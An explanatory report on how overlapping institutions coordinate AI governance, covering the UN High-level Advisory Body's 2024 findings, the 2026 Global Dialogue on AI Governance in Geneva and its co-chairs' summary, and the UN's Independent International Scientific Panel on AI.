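# How neutral and multistakeholder forums coordinate distributed AI governance

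## Distributed AI governance and the work of a coordinating body

Distributed AI governance is the governing of artificial intelligence by many partly overlapping laws, institutions, standards and voluntary commitments, with no single authority above them. This is how the world governs AI now, though nobody designed the system as a whole. A company that releases a new AI system may have to satisfy a European regulation, several national laws, a technical standard and its own safety policy, while governments at a summit ask it for promises that no court can enforce.

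A coordinating body is an organisation or forum that connects separate governance arrangements without commanding them. The United Nations runs some of these bodies, while groups of states, small countries, and mixed groups of companies, academics and campaigners run others. Their work matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because a few companies in a few countries build these systems, which affect everyone else.

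### Why no single body governs AI

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, bases its case for global governance on the fact that AI systems operate across borders, beyond the reach of any one country's laws. It adds that a leading AI company, by reducing risks before release, can often influence how people use a system abroad more directly than most governments can acting alone.

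A world regulator, the simplest arrangement, would need a treaty approved by the states where the leading companies are based, and those states have the most to lose from it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles to serious cooperation, none of which will go away with time alone: AI is central to competition between states, international institutions already work badly, and governments disagree about priorities.

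An existing UN agency also cannot easily expand to coordinate AI governance, because each has a mandate for only part of AI. UNESCO deals mainly with ministries of education, science and culture; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with ministries of telecommunications; and the International Labour Organization with ministries of labour.

Some people think distributed AI governance is a good thing. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that consolidation is premature because no single government or body will have the capacity to keep up with a technology this complex and fast-moving. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil-society group, favors many venues for a more practical reason. Campaigners who get nowhere in one venue can try another, whereas a central body might be closed and opaque. Both arguments depend on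 the venues learning from one another.

### The main arrangements

In the table below, "binds" means a legal duty. A political promise does not count.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Companies and public bodies within one country's reach | People abroad, who may still feel the effects |
| EU AI Act | Firms that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including foreign firms | Non-EU governments, which have no vote on it |
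| Council of Europe convention on AI (a human-rights treaty, separate from the EU) | States that ratify it | Most African and Asian states, which took no part in drafting it |
| OECD AI Principles (from a club of mostly rich economies) | No one; governments adhere as a political commitment | Most low-income countries |
| G7 Hiroshima process (seven large industrial democracies) | No one; developers may follow its code of conduct | Every other state, when the seven write the text |
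| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024 and their successors) | No one; governments sign declarations | States that get no invitation or decline to sign |
| AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced AI; some now use "security" in their names) | No one; they test models largely by agreement with developers | Countries without an institute |
| Standards bodies (ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE) | No one, until a law or contract requires the standard | Countries and groups that cannot afford to send experts |
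| Company safety frameworks | No one in most places; the company makes the commitment and can rewrite it | Governments and the public, who have no say in the text |
| United Nations | No one, in its AI-specific texts; older treaties bind their parties | No state; companies and civil society have no vote |

The four standards bodies had adopted three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, according to the United Nations report. They share no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The Advisory Body also listed 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. It listed another 27 more general instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, so a human-rights covenant from the 1960s can have more legal force over an AI system than anything the UN has written about AI.

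Most of the bodies in the table began in Western capitals, but in July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored the membership rules and priorities of fifteen arrangements, including this proposal. The priorities score is the total weight a text gives to sovereignty, development and openness, minus the weight it gives to rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI bodies zero, and the proposed Chinese organisation +2.

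Small differences on that scale mean little. The index has three terms on one side and two on the other. The team, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also scored the Chinese proposal from a founding statement but several rivals from negotiated legal texts. The broad pattern is harder to dismiss. Bodies that screen their members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state give more room to development. A government outside the Western groups may therefore want a different agenda rather than membership.

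### What political scientists call a regime complex

A patchwork like this is usually called a regime complex, a term from Raustiala and Victor's (2004) study of who owns plant genes, *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. For centuries nobody owned them, and anyone could take a cutting or a few seeds. During the twentieth century governments turned plant genes into property without any single treaty. The rules developed in five places: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food and agriculture agency, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the UN convention on biodiversity. National laws, above all in the United States and the European Union, influenced all five.

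Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The most important word in that definition is "nonhierarchical", which means that no rule determines which institution prevails when two disagree, and an agreement in one forum does not automatically apply in the others.

They expected four things of such a system. First, old rules would shape new ones, because negotiators never start from nothing. Second, states would shop for the forum that suited them. Third, rules would contradict each other where institutions meet, because different ministries negotiate them on different timetables. Fourth, negotiators would cover the contradictions with broad language and leave its meaning to be worked out in practice. All four are easy to recognise in AI. The Chinese proposal goes a step beyond forum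 shopping. Guey and colleagues read it as dissatisfied states building a new forum rather than working only within the old ones.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was an early statement that AI fits the description, and Geith (2026) reaches a similar view in a later survey. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, a 2025 inventory by Geith and others covers more than a hundred institutions and shows a field with no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour should worry a coordinating body most, because it suggests that many institutions are doing roughly the same job.

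In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) argued that a regime complex, a loosely coupled set of institutions, could do better on climate than any politically feasible single regime, because governments differ so much in what they are willing and able to do. But they saw little reason to expect the emerging system to cut emissions fast enough to meet the widely discussed goal of limiting warming to two degrees.

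A more basic objection is that the model fits only ordinary commercial AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that American export controls on chips and China's drive to make its own are "opposed security architectures" with incompatible aims, which no better-designed institution will reconcile. This seems right about chips, but it goes too far as a claim about everything to do with frontier AI. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in 2023, along with Britain. Signing a declaration commits a country to little, though, and does not show that either side would open its laboratories.

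### Multilateral, multistakeholder, neutral, non-aligned

A forum is multilateral if governments make its decisions. It is multistakeholder if companies, civil society, academics and engineers can take part alongside governments. Participants do not necessarily get a vote, and many forums let companies speak but leave decisions to states. A neutral convener is a host that the parties to a dispute accept because they do not see it as favouring any of them. Non-aligned means not committed to any of the rival great powers. When capitalised, it refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, which a group of states founded in 1961.

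People run these words together, but a forum can have any one of the properties and lack the other three:

- The G7 is multilateral only. Seven governments decide, companies have no seat, and all seven are the United States or its allies.
- The consortium that the US government set up in February 2024 to support its AI safety institute was multistakeholder only. It took in companies, universities, civil-society groups and some state and local governments, but a single national government ran it.
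- The talks that Norway brokered before the 2002 ceasefire in Sri Lanka had a neutral convener and nothing else on the list. One government sat opposite an armed movement, the Tamil Tigers, and the host belonged to NATO.
- The World Social Forum, a gathering of activists that first met in Brazil in 2001, is non-aligned only. It sides with no great power, but governments and companies are not members, and it openly takes sides on economic policy.

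The difference between neutral and non-aligned matters most in practice here. A government can declare itself non-aligned, because non-alignment is a foreign policy, but whether a host is neutral in a particular dispute depends on other people's opinion, which can change. Many Sri Lankans later accused Norway, which had mediated in their civil war, of favouring the Tamil Tigers.

### Five coordinating functions

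A coordinating body can do five kinds of work for a distributed system.

1. Convening means getting parties into one conversation who would otherwise not meet, or would meet only as opponents. The product is a record, a set of contacts and sometimes an agreed text.
2. Supplying shared evidence means collecting research on what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, and having experts whom all sides accept assess it. Governments can then disagree about policy without also disagreeing about the facts.
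3. Making rules and tests comparable is what specialists call interoperability: people in one jurisdiction can compare or accept the rules, tests or reports of another, even though the two are not identical. In Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, researchers give the example of the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, which can connect to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.
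4. Building capacity means giving governments and researchers the training, data, computing power and money without which a seat at the table is worth little.
5. Passing on warnings means carrying news of a dangerous incident or a newly discovered risk from whoever sees it first to others who could be hurt by it.

Coordination differs in kind from making binding rules, verifying compliance and enforcing the rules. A state or company that refuses to cooperate with a coordinating body loses some goodwill and perhaps some useful information, but refusing a body with those harder powers breaches a duty and may lead to an inspection or a penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can verify that states are keeping to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because states first agreed to a treaty.

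The Advisory Body drew a similar line when it ranked seven possible international functions by what it called institutional "hardness". The softest were horizon scanning and building scientific consensus. Next came aligning rules, mediating between standards, cross-border testing, and collaboration on data, computing power and talent, followed by reporting and peer review. The hardest were making norms and holding people to them. The ranking shows that the boundary is gradual. A government that agrees to report on itself and let others question the report has accepted a mild form of verification, even if nobody can punish it for a bad answer.

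### How to govern without command

One way international organisations with few powers get things done is through orchestration, which *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines as mobilising an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, in pursuit of a shared goal. The orchestrator looks for an intermediary that already wants roughly the same thing, then offers it support, such as money, staff, guidance, approval or public endorsement. Because the support is conditional, the orchestrator gains some influence over what the intermediary does.

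A government that delegates work to a contractor can write the terms, check the work and end the contract, whereas an orchestrator can only persuade or stop helping. *Orchestration* (2015), a book chapter on the same idea, classifies governing as direct or indirect, and as hard or soft. Issuing orders to the people whose behaviour is at stake is direct and hard, working with them by consent is direct and soft, delegation is indirect and hard, and orchestration is indirect and soft. International organisations often resort to orchestration because their members give them narrow mandates, small budgets and close supervision.

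Abbott and colleagues give an example relevant to the fifth function. Some member states of the World Health Organization wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting outbreaks of infectious disease. Once the internet made it possible, the organisation enlisted new networks to spread outbreak information. By the time governments realised this, the networks had proved useful during the SARS epidemic, and governments ratified them retroactively. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass on warnings about AI. However, outbreaks show up in hospitals and local newspapers, while a dangerous test result inside an AI company may leave no outside trace unless the company reports it.

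A typical weakness of orchestration is that the orchestrator has to choose partners for their goals and accept whatever abilities they have. In Kosovo after the war, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic citizens' groups to promote reconciliation. The groups fully believed in this aim, and people on every side of the ethnic divide despised them for it. A forum on AI could easily have the same problem. The organisations most eager to help it will tend to be those that already agree with it, while a frontier developer or a great power can choose to stay away.

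Still, the method suits a regime complex. In *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Abbott (2013) proposed that leading organisations link existing institutions, support the weaker ones and encourage new ones where there are gaps. In 2024 the UN's advisers proposed much the same for AI.

### The High-level Advisory Body and the 118 countries

The UN Secretary-General first proposed an advisory group on AI in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. He convened the group on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations. They came from government, companies, universities and civil society, and served as individuals. The members met in New York in early December 2023, and their interim report later that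 month set out principles and the ladder of functions. The group then consulted for months, holding 18 specialist sessions involving more than 500 experts, receiving over 250 written submissions, and meeting again in Geneva and Singapore.

Respondents to the consultation disagreed about how much power a new body should have. Some wanted one with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. But according to the feedback on monitoring, verification and enforcement, treaty obligations would have to come first, and nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI as a technology. The Advisory Body chose the more cautious position. Its final report of September 2024 is a majority consensus, so members did not have to agree with every point.

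The report's best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of the seven AI governance initiatives the Advisory Body picked. Another 21 had taken part in only one, and seven had taken part in all of them. The initiatives were the OECD principles and the G20 principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024), a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that began with mostly advanced economies), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024). The Advisory Body counted a country as taking part if it had endorsed the relevant text or, for the convention, had joined the drafting.

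Participation varied widely by region. Of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 48 had joined nothing on the list, as had 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All but one of the 23 Eastern European states had joined something on the list, as had all 29 states in the "Western European and Others" group.

The Advisory Body's results depend a good deal on how it counted. The finding that only seven countries had joined every initiative is almost uninformative, because the list included a G7 statement and so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The figure of 118 countries that had joined none is more informative, but the Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and UN texts, and membership of the European Union or the African Union did not by itself count as participation. If the list had included the AI resolution that the General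 Assembly adopted unanimously in March 2024, hardly any country would have been at zero. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the 118 had joined none of the interregional initiatives on the list than to call them "missing entirely", as the United Nations press release did.

That is still a serious absence, since governments were writing the early texts on advanced AI in the clubs. The Advisory Body pointed to subjects that the major initiatives had neglected and that some regions cared about more, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in war. The count dates from 2024, and the group expected its map to be out of date within months.

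The report responded to these gaps with a design in which existing institutions would keep their work and the UN would connect them. The UN announced this as the foundation of a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture" for AI governance. The report made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for AI data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue". The office would have been what political scientists call an orchestrator.

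This plan gave four of the five coordinating functions a body of their own, but not the function of passing on warnings. Governments were to share serious incidents voluntarily at the policy dialogue, and the panel could issue special reports on new risks, but the dialogue would meet only every six months, which is too seldom for urgent warnings. The Advisory Body also left open whether to add stronger powers later, writing that its calculations might change if the risks became more acute.

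Governments acted quickly on part of the plan. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) records that the recommendations helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted the same month. In it, the members committed to creating two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

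## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments discuss AI governance with companies, academics, engineers and civil society. It is open to every UN member and has no power to make rules. Governments promised it in September 2024 and set its terms in General Assembly resolution 79/325, which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

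### What the resolution permits and excludes

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists seven topics for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity between countries
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the interoperability of different approaches to governance
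- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Almost any civilian question about AI fits somewhere on that list, but governments limited the resolution and the Dialogue's activities to "the non-military domain". That limit is hard to apply to frontier AI, because the same model can help a bank repair its software and help an army break into another organization's. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* warned during the negotiations that the limit might exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. A delegate can presumably still raise the civilian risks of such a system, but the resolution does not define which risks count as civilian.

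The only document each meeting has to produce is a co-chairs' summary, which participants neither negotiate nor adopt. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a New York University paper, calls this a "non-negotiating format". The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. They have more influence than the word "summary" suggests, because nobody else has to approve their account of where the participants agreed.

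### How the follow-up shrank between drafts

For much of 2025, negotiators expected the discussions to lead to a formal text. Their plan for what would follow the Dialogue changed with every draft.

| Text | What would follow the discussions |
|---|---|
| Zero draft | A co-chairs' summary, then a review of the Dialogue itself |
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt |
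| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before that review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration that governments would negotiate and other participants could endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | Consultations among governments on "common understandings", to feed into the review |

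The last change was the most important. Under the July draft from the UN General Assembly, governments would hold "negotiations" on a "declaration" that companies and civil society could sign. By August, "consultations" had replaced the negotiations, and the declaration had been removed.

The military exclusion, by contrast, became firmer. The 4 June draft mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. Three weeks later, negotiators added an explicit statement that the resolution did not cover military uses, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In July they extended the exclusion to everything the Dialogue and the Panel do.

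The final text also dropped two smaller duties, which matters for the complaints people made after the first meeting. CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy, reports in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* that the May draft required the co-chairs to consult governments and other participants when writing their summary, and to pass participants' suggestions on to the scientific panel.

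Some outside groups, as well as governments, wanted the weak result. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) supported non-binding outcomes so that participants could share experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital asked that the Dialogue avoid outcomes negotiated purely by states, since civil society would have no part in them. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the June draft because they wanted more help with national AI policies and a leading role for states. A summary that nobody negotiates was probably the only outcome all these parties could accept.

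### Geneva, July 2026

On 31 October 2025, the Assembly's President appointed the first co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. From January they held regional, thematic and online consultations. Staff from four parts of the UN supported them within existing resources.

The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an assessment from the research group Digital Futures Lab, Aneja and Gupta (2026) add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent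 more than any other group. They also credit the organisers with asking what the Dialogue could add to existing forums.

The United Nations sorted the resolution's seven topics into four themes, each with its own discussion:

1. AI's opportunities and its implications for society.
2. Bridging divides between countries, which took in capacity building and open-source AI.
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with interoperability.
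4. Human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that one government and one outside participant chaired each discussion. Anyone who wanted stricter safety testing had to argue for it in a session that was also about making different rules compatible. That is a separate problem, and in some ways a more comfortable one for governments, because two countries can make their rules compatible even if those rules are weak.

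The meeting took place on 6 and 7 July. On the first morning the scientific panel presented its preliminary report, and governments and other participants then gave statements in plenary. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the discussions on opportunities and on divides as starting at the same hour that afternoon, so a government with one delegate had to choose between them. The safety discussion took up nearly three hours of the second day.

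The programme gave governments two hours of plenary on the first day, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an unofficial automatic transcript, shows a further ninety minutes on the second. If every delegation had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds. National statements in that format can put a position on record, but they leave no time for replies.

The second day also covered coordination within the UN. Officials presented an expanded version of the UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 AI initiatives across the organisation. A UNESCO official said that only 87 of the initiatives they had mapped involved more than one UN body.

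Sources disagree on how many people and countries attended the Dialogue. The UN's official web page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number of countries, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 outside organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the totals at over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. The lowest figures, about 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, are in *Governing AI Together* (2026) from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups. The counts may cover different things, such as registrations, badges collected or online viewers. The UN's 163 is the safest figure for countries, because UN staff organised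 the meeting and published the number afterwards.

The United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, stayed outside the Dialogue or at its edges, according to Aneja and Gupta.

### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their summary within eleven weeks of the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

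- AI holds great promise for development and for people's lives, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries gain capacity and not only access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harm, must count at every stage of an AI system's life.
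- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The UN, with its universal membership, offers a distinctive place to look for agreement and to make existing initiatives more coherent.

Nobody at the meeting disputed the four areas, so governments with opposite policies could sign all of them. The words "safe" and "safety" appear in none of the four, although most groups outside government had ranked safety first and one of the four discussions was about safe AI. Risks and harms come up only in general terms or in connection with children. Capacity, which governments had ranked first, appears in two of the areas.

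One explanation is that the co-chairs, both diplomats, gave more weight to what governments had told them. Another is that everyone favours safety in general, but agreement fails once somebody names a test, a threshold or a company. Both could be true. Interoperability, which shared a session with safety, did make the list, so pairing the two may have helped the less contentious topic.

CADE notes that, besides the areas of convergence, the summary captures the main discussions, including calls for investment in computing power and skills. Later negotiators can still take up a proposal recorded only in those discussions, though they have less reason to assume that governments already accept it.

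### The path to the Compact review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, ten months after the first. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are the ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The meeting cannot adopt anything, but the co-chairs will decide which topics get time and write the second summary.

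Williams and Cha must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The consultations must take account of the summaries and of contributions from other participants, but only governments decide what is agreed. This is the first point in the process at which governments have to agree on anything about AI governance, and the required agreement is narrow. For example, they might agree that incident reporting is a priority without any government promising to report incidents. The resolution does not specify what form the understandings should take or what happens if the talks fail.

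In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the first two Dialogues prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with six annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out, starting with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with the format they describe, in which the Dialogues cannot negotiate. The two meetings could supply ideas, but the drafting would have to happen in the consultations, and governments had already removed the word "declaration" from that stage.

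The last step is the General Assembly's high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. As he sets out the options, governments could:

- renew the Dialogue and the Panel as they are
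- give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome
- open talks on an international legal instrument on AI
- decide that the new bodies are ineffective and end the UN's mandate on AI

Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the arrangements, but it does not have to. The resolution sets no end date for the Dialogue, so the meetings would probably continue if governments failed to decide. Continuing without a decision looks more likely than closure or a treaty, particularly after a UN committee split in a vote in November 2026.

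### A proposal for a safety baseline

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, academics and civil society, chaired the safety discussion on 7 July with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, Finlay proposed that participants define a shared baseline of good practice on AI safety, so that each later Dialogue could measure how far companies and governments had come and what was still missing.

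An organisation without Finlay's position would have started with a written submission, where a detailed idea can get lost. ITU's public account of the submissions was mainly a ranking of themes. In such a ranking, a ten-page design for a safety baseline counts only as one more submission about safety.

Finlay opened the discussion, and the panellists who followed had three minutes each. The discussion still tested her proposal to some extent. Bogantes Zamora proposed a similar idea, "minimal viable interoperability", under which countries would agree before the 2027 meeting on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reports. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, gave grounds for optimism, saying that his colleagues had been comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and had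 found far more in common than gaps.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, was less sure. His company had tried to use AI to match one set of rules to another and found that the same word could mean different duties. He said "transparency" in an international standard meant that a model should be explainable, whereas under the EU AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. So a shared vocabulary would not be enough, and someone would have to match the rules control by control. This is a serious objection to any baseline assembled from existing texts, and it is too detailed for a two-day meeting to resolve.

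The hope for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" is the closest match to Finlay's proposal among the areas of convergence in the summary that followed. It keeps the proposal's general direction, but the areas of convergence do not include the baseline or regular measurement against it.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), published on 21 September, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora again called on the UN to develop a baseline. This time they named its parts: the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the technical standards that engineers already use. They also asked for independent tests of new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release. The UN could compile a baseline from existing texts under its present powers,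 but compulsory testing would need national laws or a treaty.

CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a joint report on the meeting in which a group of civil-society coalitions asked the co-chairs to write "red lines" into their summary. These would have prohibited mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. None of these prohibitions is among the areas of convergence. At least one of them, on lethal force, also conflicts with the resolution's military exclusion.

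The baseline could still advance if Williams and Cha choose it as a topic for May and a government then argues for it in the consultations, in which the Partnership on AI will not take part. A supportive minister may therefore help an outside group more than a good submission. Costa Rica is the obvious sponsor for the baseline, but the supporters of red lines will need to find one.

### Participation and influence

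The best argument for the Dialogue starts with its attendance. In 2024, 118 countries had joined none of the interregional initiatives on the UN advisers' list. If all 163 delegations in Geneva came from the UN's 193 member states, 30 states were absent, so at least 88 of those 118 countries took part. The advisers had counted endorsements of texts, and attending a meeting is easier than endorsing a text, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but the change is still large for two years.

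Oweke explains that this matters to the governments concerned because many of them have spent years trying to correct international tax and debt arrangements that richer countries designed. They see the UN as a way to avoid repeating that experience with AI, by taking part before the rules are settled. He also argues that the Dialogue has an advantage over the national AI summits, whose declarations have had uneven effects, because its summaries feed into consultations and then into a review with the authority to change the UN's role. The procedure does work this way, but the review will lead to a decision only if governments want one at that point.

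Critics accept most of the case for participation but complain that nobody can see what it achieved. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, 180 people met in Geneva for a day of discussions on AI governance. Civil society was the largest group, with 70 people, while 19 came from governments and 17 from industry. The Global Network Initiative reports that four working groups in the session on the design of AI governance all concluded that international forums had created places to talk but had not been open about how outside input shapes the results.

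Speaking at that session before the groups met, López and Tammsaar pointed to the breadth of the consultation and acknowledged that it had not yet reached some voices. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) adds that they spoke of turning the momentum into institutional follow-through and of including more regions before New York. López had already said at the opening of the Dialogue that its credibility came from an "open and participatory process". These remarks reasonably address who was heard, but not what happened to submissions after they arrived, and neither account of the session records a reply on that point.

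Aneja and Gupta go further, arguing that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that more action is needed rather than more talk. They want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure by AI companies, enforceable red lines and practical tools for regulators. They also complain that the meeting largely avoided the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance. Governments had excluded the use of AI in war through the resolution. Surveillance by police or civilian agencies was well within the terms, so its absence reflects what participants chose to discuss.

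Their broader demand exceeds the forum's mandate. The forum may only write summaries, so it cannot oblige a company to disclose anything, and governments agreed to create it only after removing even a voluntary declaration. Only the Compact review could change this. The co-chairs, Williams and Cha, could address the complaint about untraceable input now. The resolution does not stop them from publishing a table that shows which proposals reached their summary, which did not, and why. They could also consult participants on a draft and send relevant suggestions to the scientific panel, as the May 2025 text would have required.

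## The UN scientific panel and shared evidence

Governments created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution as the Dialogue, and its members presented their first findings on the opening morning in Geneva. They assess research, report what it shows, and leave policy decisions to governments.

### What shared evidence can do

Suppose two delegations oppose limits on AI models that anyone can download. One thinks the models are harmless. The other accepts that criminals will misuse some of them, but its own companies cannot afford to build models from scratch. New evidence of misuse might change the first delegation's mind but would do little to persuade the second, which needs money or computing power. Without an assessment that both trust, a negotiator cannot tell the two positions apart or know what to offer each delegation.

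Shared terms help in the same way. Delegates use "open source" to mean several different things, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) separated them in its preliminary report of July 2026. Developers of proprietary models release nothing substantial. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can adapt the model but not reproduce it. Open-source models also come with some of the ingredients, such as training data. In open development, which is rare, the whole process is public. The Panel compared how much control outsiders gain with how far a developer can still prevent misuse, and it rated the developer's ability "almost none" for all three open kinds. A delegate can use that comparison as easily to promote open models as to restrict them.

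In the UN press release for the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, credited the report with a "shared scientific language". He also called its findings "independently verified", which goes too far, because the Panel's mandate is to analyse existing research and it has no laboratory and no right to inspect a company's models.

### Choosing the forty members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected that the UN was overreaching its mandate.

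Under the resolution, no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

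Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, though disclosure does not remove them. As UN "experts on mission", each has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Oweke, the former negotiator, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding everyone from industry would have deprived the Panel of people who know how companies build advanced models, but including them is awkward because the Panel itself complains about companies testing their own products.

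The resolution allows the Panel to form working groups but is vague about procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and did not specify how to settle the rules. This could matter when members disagree seriously, because governments have approved no procedure for publishing the views of a minority on the Panel.

### How the Panel wrote its preliminary report

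The members first met in March, gathered in Madrid in April for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings. They published on 1 July. The report covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
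- management, governance and reliability

The members agreed to work by broad consensus, which did not require everyone to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Such a rule filters out eccentric claims, but it can also exclude early warnings, which have few supporters at first.

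Unlike UN climate reports, the Panel's report does not grade confidence in each finding, so a result that many teams have reproduced appears in much the same tone as a figure from a single study. The closest it comes to grading is a list of subjects on which the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, how much it helps private actors create a pandemic, and whether existing governance instruments work.

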